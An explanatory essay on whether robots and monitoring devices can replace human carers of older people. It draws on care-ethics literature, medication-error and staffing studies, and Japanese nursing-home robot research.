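### A task, a post or a relationship

A machine replaces a task when no carer has to do or check it any more, as when a dispenser releases the evening tablets and nobody visits to hand them out. It replaces a post when the rota has fewer people on it. It replaces the caring relationship when nobody is left who knows the older person, notices changes in them and is responsible for what happens to them.

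Automating some of carers' tasks does not always reduce the number of carers a home needs. Suppose two carers look after 40 residents at night, and each spends three hours of the shift on checking rounds. Sensors that make the rounds unnecessary would free six hours of their time. But if some residents need two people to turn them in bed, the home still needs both carers all night. The carers can spend the six hours on residents, but the home saves no wages.

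### The argument for replacement

At its strongest, the argument for replacing carers with machines goes like this:

1. Care consists of tasks, such as washing, feeding, lifting, giving medicine and watching for falls.
2. Machines can do each task at least as safely as the carers who are actually available.
3. If machines do every task safely, the care as a whole is safe.
4. The older person loses nothing that anyone owes them.

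It follows that replacing carers with machines is permissible and that, where nobody can find a carer, a machine is better than no care.

The argument is persuasive largely because it compares the machine with the care "actually available", such as a tired assistant in a home that is two people short, and not with an ideal nurse. Replacing the whole relationship requires all four claims to be true. Replacing a medicine round requires much less, and to be better than no care, the machine only has to do more good than harm.

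### Whether care consists of tasks

Care systems already divide care into tasks. Assessors judge how much help someone needs by whether they can eat, wash, dress, use the toilet and move about. This list is a good guide to the work, but it leaves out how a carer decides what to do next. A carer who arrives to wash a man may learn that his friend has died and make him a cup of tea instead, which would be recorded as a missed task.

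Supporters of replacement can fairly answer that deciding is also one of a carer's tasks, and AI models are getting better at such decisions. But if those tasks include judging what matters to a person on a particular morning, it is much harder to show that machines can do all of them.

In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Sorell and Draper (2014) say a robot can have "presence", meaning that a person near it no longer feels alone, much as a child feels less alone with a familiar cuddly toy. They think a companion robot needs presence, but that presence falls far short of care.

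### How often human carers fail

Human carers make many mistakes. Barber, Alldred and colleagues (2009), in *Care homes' use of medicines study*, checked the medicines of 256 residents in 55 British care homes and found at least one error for about 70% of them. Staff got 8.4% of the doses wrong, which is about two errors every three days for someone who takes eight doses a day. Most of the errors had little potential to do harm. The figures are old, and homes that have since moved to electronic records may do better.

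Human carers also leave tasks undone. In *Registered Nurse Burnout, Job Dissatisfaction, and Missed Care in Nursing Homes*, White, Aiken and McHugh (2019) surveyed 687 nurses in American nursing homes and found that 72% had missed at least one necessary task on their last shift for lack of time or resources. Staff may also fail to notice or record what happens, as in the Japanese care home where they recorded 21 of 74 falls.

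Some human carers neglect or abuse the people they look after. Yon and colleagues (2019), in *The prevalence of elder abuse in institutional settings*, combined surveys in which 64% of staff admitted to some form of abuse in the past year, including neglect and verbal abuse. Among residents, 11.6% reported neglect. Mihailov and Wangmo (2025), in *Does Humanness Matter?*, cite such research to argue that human company is not always good for an older person. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, describe a case from a British parliamentary report in which a man in hospital had asked for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. When his wife complained, the nurse replied that staff would have changed the sheets.

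In many places there is no human carer for a machine to replace. Japan's care workforce fell by 28,000 to 2.126 million in fiscal 2023, the first fall since the country's care insurance began in 2000 (The Japan News, *Nursing care workers in Japan fall to 2.13 million*, 2025). *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites official projections of a shortage of 570,000 workers by 2040.

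### A fair comparison

These figures show that a machine does not have to be perfect to match a human carer. But the comparison is easy to get wrong, and the errors usually favour the machine.

A dispenser's 99.9% rate of opening on time can't be compared directly with the 8.4% of doses that staff get wrong, because the dispenser only releases what someone has put into it. In the British homes, pharmacies made errors in 9.8% of the items they supplied, and doctors in 8.3% of prescriptions. The dispenser would pass those errors on, whereas a carer who knows the resident's usual tablets might catch some of them. A fair test would require following each dose from the prescription until the person swallows it, with and without the machine.

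A fair comparison between machines and human carers also requires that both look after the same kinds of people. Carers look after everyone, including residents who hit out or cannot swallow, while trials of machines often leave out the hardest cases, as the Korean smart-speaker programme did. Errors also have to be counted in the same way. Researchers found the medication errors by checking records and watching staff at work. A machine's own log is not comparable, because it may record a dose as taken when it is in a pocket.

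Comparing machines with the carers available also gives homes an incentive to cut staff. If a home cuts staff, its carers will make errors more often, and the same machine will look better by comparison. A regulator should therefore compare the machine with a properly staffed home as well.

A comparison of machines with human carers should include the people whose work the machines depend on. Research reviewed by Eggleston and colleagues found that robots create work, such as maintenance, fixing technical problems and helping residents use them. One early adopter quoted in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) complained of too many false alarms.

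On present evidence, machines can match available carers at a few narrow tasks, such as opening a drawer at the right time or noticing a fall at night when nobody is in the room. For lifting, dressing and washing, there are no reliable figures for how often either machines or human carers fail.

### What carers notice along the way

A carer who helps the 84-year-old woman dress may also notice, without being asked to look, that her ankles have swollen, that yesterday's lunch is still in the fridge, and that she holds on to the wall more than she did last week. If separate machines handled the dressing, the meals and the tablets, each could work perfectly while nobody connected the swollen ankles with her new medicine.

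Tasks can also conflict. Suppose the dispenser releases the woman's blood pressure tablet at eight, as her doctor prescribed, but she has been sick since noon and has drunk very little. The tablet could make her faint when she stands up. A carer might hold it back and phone the pharmacist. Without that check, she could fall even though the dispenser gave the prescribed dose and the robot brought her walking frame to the right place.

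Sensors can take away some of the chances staff have to notice problems. In a Japanese government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 32% of care workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced their visits to residents' rooms. Fewer visits save time and let residents sleep, but staff also see the residents less often.

A home carer, however, may be with the woman for an hour a day, while a sensor works for all 24, and a gradual slowing of her walk over two months is easier to find in data than to see. In principle, general AI models also don't need a list of things to look for, but in practice they depend on their instructions, as Gemini did with the staged falls. Machines and carers will probably each catch some things the other misses, but nobody knows how many in either case. Until someone measures this, the safest arrangement is for a person who knows the woman to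 see her regularly, even if machines do most of the tasks between visits.

### Faults that every machine shares

A fault in a machine's software can leave everyone who owns that model without help on the same night, whereas a carer who forgets a visit leaves one person without help.

Suppose 10,000 people who live alone each need a check every evening. Carers miss one check in 1,000, or ten on an average evening. Machines could have the same average failure rate but all fail together, missing all 10,000 checks on one evening in every 1,000 and none on the others. If local services can visit 500 people at short notice, they can reach all ten people the carers miss on an average evening, but when the machines fail, 9,500 people get no visit.

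Such a fault is also hard to find by testing. The fleet would make 3.65 million checks in a year, and there is a 69% chance that the bad evening would not occur in that time. The rule of three would then give a failure rate below one in 1.2 million, when the true rate is one in 1,000. The rule is wrong here because all the checks depend on the same software, so the year provides only 365 independent trials.

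A shared fault can also harm the same person repeatedly. If a care assistant misjudges how much help a stooped woman needs, a colleague on the next shift may judge differently. A machine that misreads her posture on Monday will probably do the same on Tuesday, and so will every other machine of its type when assessing someone with a similar stoop.

Human carers, like machines, can fail many at a time, as when flu goes round a home or snow closes the roads. Machines have a large advantage in that a maker who finds a mistake can correct it in every home within days, while teaching the same lesson to thousands of carers takes years. But matching the carers' average failure rate is not enough, because many machines can fail at once. A council that replaces evening visits with machines should buy from at least two suppliers whose systems share as little as possible, and should know how many homes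 its staff could reach on a night when one system fails.

### Contact, control and deception

Even perfectly safe machines might take away something that people owe to those they care for. *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006), by a philosopher and an aged-care consultant, makes the best-known case for this view.

Sparrow and Sparrow argue that managers under financial pressure would use robots to cut staff, whatever the designers intended, because staff accounted for 75–80% of running costs in homes for people with high needs. Residents would then lose human contact, since many frail people have regular contact only with whoever washes them, feeds them or cleans their rooms. Older Australians who lived alone spent over 79% of their waking hours by themselves. Sparrow and Sparrow therefore object even to robot cleaners. They accept robots that help carers lift people or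 carry trays, provided that the home does not reduce its staff or their hours, but they doubt that homes would keep to this.

They also argue that robots would weaken people's control over their lives. When a cleaner moves a chair because its owner asks, another person has taken the owner's wishes seriously. A robot can move the chair just as well, but it doesn't give the owner that recognition.

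Their argument about deception concerns robots that offer companionship or affection. Some people will feel cared for by such a robot, but only, they argue, because of a false belief about it. Most people want to have friends, not merely to believe that they do, so the false belief leaves them no better off, even if it makes them happier. Anyone who sets out to create that belief, however kindly, is manipulating them.

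Sharkey and Sharkey share many of these worries. Besides contact and deception, they discuss privacy, loss of liberty, the treatment of people as objects, and who is responsible when an older person controls the robot. They also cite medical evidence on contact, including a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago in which the lonelier ones were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. Early dementia can also make people withdraw, so the loneliness may be partly a result of the disease, but other studies they cite found similar links.

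They think, however, that Sparrow and Sparrow oversimplify the issue of deception. People can enjoy a robot pet while knowing that it is a machine, much as they enjoy a play. A robot pet may also benefit its owner through contact with other people. An 84-year-old man talked much more to his children after he got a robot dog, because it gave them something to talk about.

The reply that people are only playing along works well for those who can tell a machine from a friend and choose to pretend. It is much weaker for someone with advanced dementia, who may not be pretending. The charge of deception also hardly applies to a hoist, a dispenser or a fall detector, because nobody mistakes these for a friend. But these machines can still replace visits, so the objection about lost contact applies to far more machines than the charge of deception does.

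Sparrow and Sparrow wrote that no existing robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. Language models have made that claim outdated for conversation, and Sparrow concedes in the later paper *Robots in aged care* that progress may overtake any particular pessimistic estimate. The argument about contact still holds, because it is a prediction about what managers will do with a capable robot, and it becomes more pressing as robots improve.

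### Why some people prefer a machine

Human contact is not always welcome. Mihailov and Wangmo, who drew on the 67 Swiss interviews described earlier, report that one older woman would rather have a robot bathe her than a series of carers, because she disliked so many people seeing her in that state. A relative made a similar point about men who feel ashamed when women wash them, a feeling that can last into severe dementia. Mihailov and Wangmo add that a robot does not judge or become irritated when someone with dementia keeps asking the same question.

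Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021) turn this into a rule in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*. People learn to use the toilet, wash and dress in private, so a helper's presence can hurt their dignity in a way that a tool does not. Robots could therefore take over these tasks. Eating, cooking and doing someone's hair should mostly stay with people, because company is part of their purpose. The rule is consistent with the American survey in which people minded a robot less for washing than for bringing a glass of water.

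Some people would most like a machine for tasks that are among those robots do worst. Simpler equipment may meet the need sooner. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest a robotic wheelchair that the person can call and direct to the toilet, which would have spared the man in hospital his long wait. Because the person controls the wheelchair, it makes them less dependent on carers without replacing a relationship.

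A preference matters little if there is no alternative. Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, warns that only richer people will be able to choose between machines and human carers. Sorell and Draper rank the older person's autonomy above safety and social contact. On their view, a woman who understands the risks may choose a robot over a human carer even if her daughter disapproves. The same principle protects a woman who refuses the robot, but only if a human carer is available.

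### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan offers the best test so far of the prediction that care homes would use robots to cut staff. Some prefectural governments began subsidising care robots in 2015, and economists have surveyed the homes that use them. Each of these robots does only part of a carer's job. The most common type was a monitoring system that alerts staff when someone has left their bed or fallen. Others help carers lift people, or help residents walk, bathe or use the toilet.

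Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 nursing homes in 2017, of which 26% had a robot. Larger homes and those with a personnel manager are more likely to buy robots, so simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading. The researchers therefore used differences in how many robots per home each prefecture planned to subsidise. If those plans affected staffing only through the robots, any extra staff in the more generous prefectures must be due to the robots. By this method, having a robot led to 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. The whole increase was in workers on flexible contracts, who are often part-time. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

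These are counts of staff, not hours worked. A home that replaces one full-time carer with two part-timers has more staff but perhaps no more care, and Eggleston and colleagues accept that care time per resident could have risen or fallen. The estimates also look too large, since the plain comparison showed only 3–8% more staff and the subsidy was usually at most about $1,000 per robot. Stanford University (2026), reporting the study's publication in August, said that care robots help "without necessarily displacing workers or lowering care quality". The data broadly support the claim about workers, but the claim about quality goes beyond them because the study inferred quality from staffing rather than measuring it.

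Three of the same economists, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, did examine quality, using surveys from 2020 and 2022. Their *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* found that staff in homes with robots shifted their effort towards tasks that need a human touch. Their summary for the Cato Institute reports that doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with about 3% more care staff, or 1.2 people per home. Homes with more robots also lost fewer staff and used restraints less. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024) reports a 26% drop in pressure sores and a 7% drop in night-time falls. However, homes that used machines to help residents move about had more falls. This may be because frail people who try to walk more also fall more, which is not always a reason to stop them.

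The gains for workers were uneven. The number of full-time care workers fell by 3%, according to ITIF, and Lee told the Kellogg Institute that robots were associated with higher demand for part-time, less experienced staff and lower demand for experienced staff. A home may find it easier to hire beginners when sensors monitor the residents. But experienced carers are probably the ones who notice that something is wrong with a resident before any sensor does.

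The better results came from homes that had more staff as well as more robots. In a separate survey of over 1,000 Japanese homes, *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality* found fewer pressure sores in homes with more full-time-equivalent staff per resident. Some of the apparent benefit of robots may therefore come from the extra staff. A home that bought the same robots to run with fewer carers could not count on the same results.

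### One carer fewer in ten

Japan has since allowed some homes to do that. The usual minimum is one carer or nurse for every three residents who need care. From fiscal 2024, private care homes of one type can have 0.9 carers or nurses for every three such residents if they use monitoring devices and other technology, according to a government summary of the rule. The idea came from the company SOMPO Care, which proposed it to a deregulation council in December 2021, according to a Japanese Cabinet Office paper.

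For a home with 90 residents, the minimum falls from 30 full-time posts to 27. A full-time carer works about 40 of the week's 168 hours and the home needs staff around the clock, so the average number of people on duty at any moment falls from roughly 7.1 to 6.4.

The conditions are sensible. Homes have to plan for emergencies with staff who live nearby, work with the makers to check the devices regularly, give staff enough rest, and keep visiting residents who need it. The draft wording in *第233回介護給付費分科会でのご意見を踏まえた審議報告記載事項の見直し案*, from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, requires a home to first try the new way of working for at least three months at normal staffing. A committee that includes care workers then judges whether safety and quality have been maintained.

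A three-month trial is too short to show much about injuries because, as in the planned study of the patrolling robot, the numbers are too small. Ninety residents would have only about four serious injuries from falls in that time. The trial can usefully show whether staff are coping, but homes should keep reporting falls, sores and hospital admissions long after they reduce staffing. A trial at normal staffing is also weak evidence of how a home would manage a night with fewer staff.

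The rule would not close Japan's gap either. Applying the same rate to every care worker in the country would free about 213,000 people, well under half of the projected shortage. Reducing paperwork may be an easier way to save staff time. The Asia Business Daily reports that the same reforms let one worker using information technology handle 49 cases instead of 44, and let staff write care plans from home.

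### The robot that did not arrive

In the mid-1990s Joseph Engelberger, an American engineer who had helped to create the industrial robot, travelled the world urging laboratories to build an "Elderly Care Giver", a single robot that would help an older person with everyday tasks at home. Such a robot was supposed to exist by now.

Germany's Fraunhofer institute launched the first Care-O-bot in 1998, but it had no hands, which disappointed Engelberger. A version with an arm followed in 2002. The fourth version, in 2014, was mainly a platform on which other laboratories could develop software. In Japan, Mitsubishi put a household robot called Wakamaru on sale in 2005 for about $14,000–15,000. It could do little for the price, few people bought it, and there was no second model. A European project called Hobbit also produced a home robot, but it never went on sale. In 2017, buyers worldwide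 bought only about 6,400 robots for assisting people with disabilities, at a time when about 125 million people were aged 80 or over.

Robots that could give physical care were scarce mainly because arms that could help someone dress or wash were hard to build, and harder to make safe beside a frail body, rather than because older people disliked robots. Developers therefore turned to easier goals. Some made single-purpose devices such as feeding arms and robot vacuum cleaners, and others made companions such as Paro, the robotic seal, which never have to lift anyone. Researchers had so few working machines that many studied people's reactions to pictures and stories of robots instead.

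Some of these obstacles are now much smaller. Robots succeed in more than half of their attempts to tidy unfamiliar homes, which was not possible even in 2020. Price is also less of an obstacle than Sparrow and Sparrow expected when they argued that robots would have to become far cheaper to compete with badly paid carers. Japanese care workers earned about 965 yen an hour in 2017, roughly $10, so the $20,000 price of 1X's NEO equals about a year of full-time wages. NEO cannot do a carer's job, and the comparison leaves out repairs and remote operators, but a robot that could do the job would no longer be too expensive.

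The difficulty of touching frail people safely has changed least. It stopped Engelberger's robot, and developers still have very little data on such contact. Sorell and Draper expected care to come to rely on a mixture of simple devices instead of one humanoid, and so far they have been right.

### Better than no care

A machine seems obviously better than nothing when nobody can find a carer. One relative in the Swiss interviews said that, in a care crisis, her generation's parents might be very happy to have a robot if the alternative was no care at all.

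For a particular person on a particular night, a machine is often better than no carer, but this depends on the machine. A fall detector that catches half of all falls is much better than none if the person understands that it misses the other half. A lifting robot that drops people may be worse than staying in bed until morning. A machine can also change what other people do. Sharkey and Sharkey fear that relatives will visit less because an older person has a robot to talk to, so the robot would worsen the lack of company it was meant to relieve.

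Sparrow and Sparrow argue that asking older people whether they would prefer a robot or nobody misrepresents the options, since a society can also pay carers more or move money from elsewhere. Japan's care workers earn over 60,000 yen a month less than the average for all industries, so low pay is part of the reason for its shortage of carers. Sparrow and Sparrow propose deliberative polling, in which a representative group of older people spends time with experts on both sides, considers the realistic alternatives and then votes. Twenty years ago they expected such a group to reject most care robots. Robots have improved since then, so a poll held now could well give a different answer. A country with too few workers of any kind may also be unable to fill its care jobs, however well it pays.

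The two positions are easier to reconcile in a single home. No carer would visit the 84-year-old woman between nine at night and eight in the morning even if she had no fall detector, so the detector replaces nobody during those hours and should be compared with having no overnight care. If the council later cancels her evening visit because she has the detector, it has replaced a carer. It then has to match what the carer did in that half hour, including noticing that her ankles had swollen.
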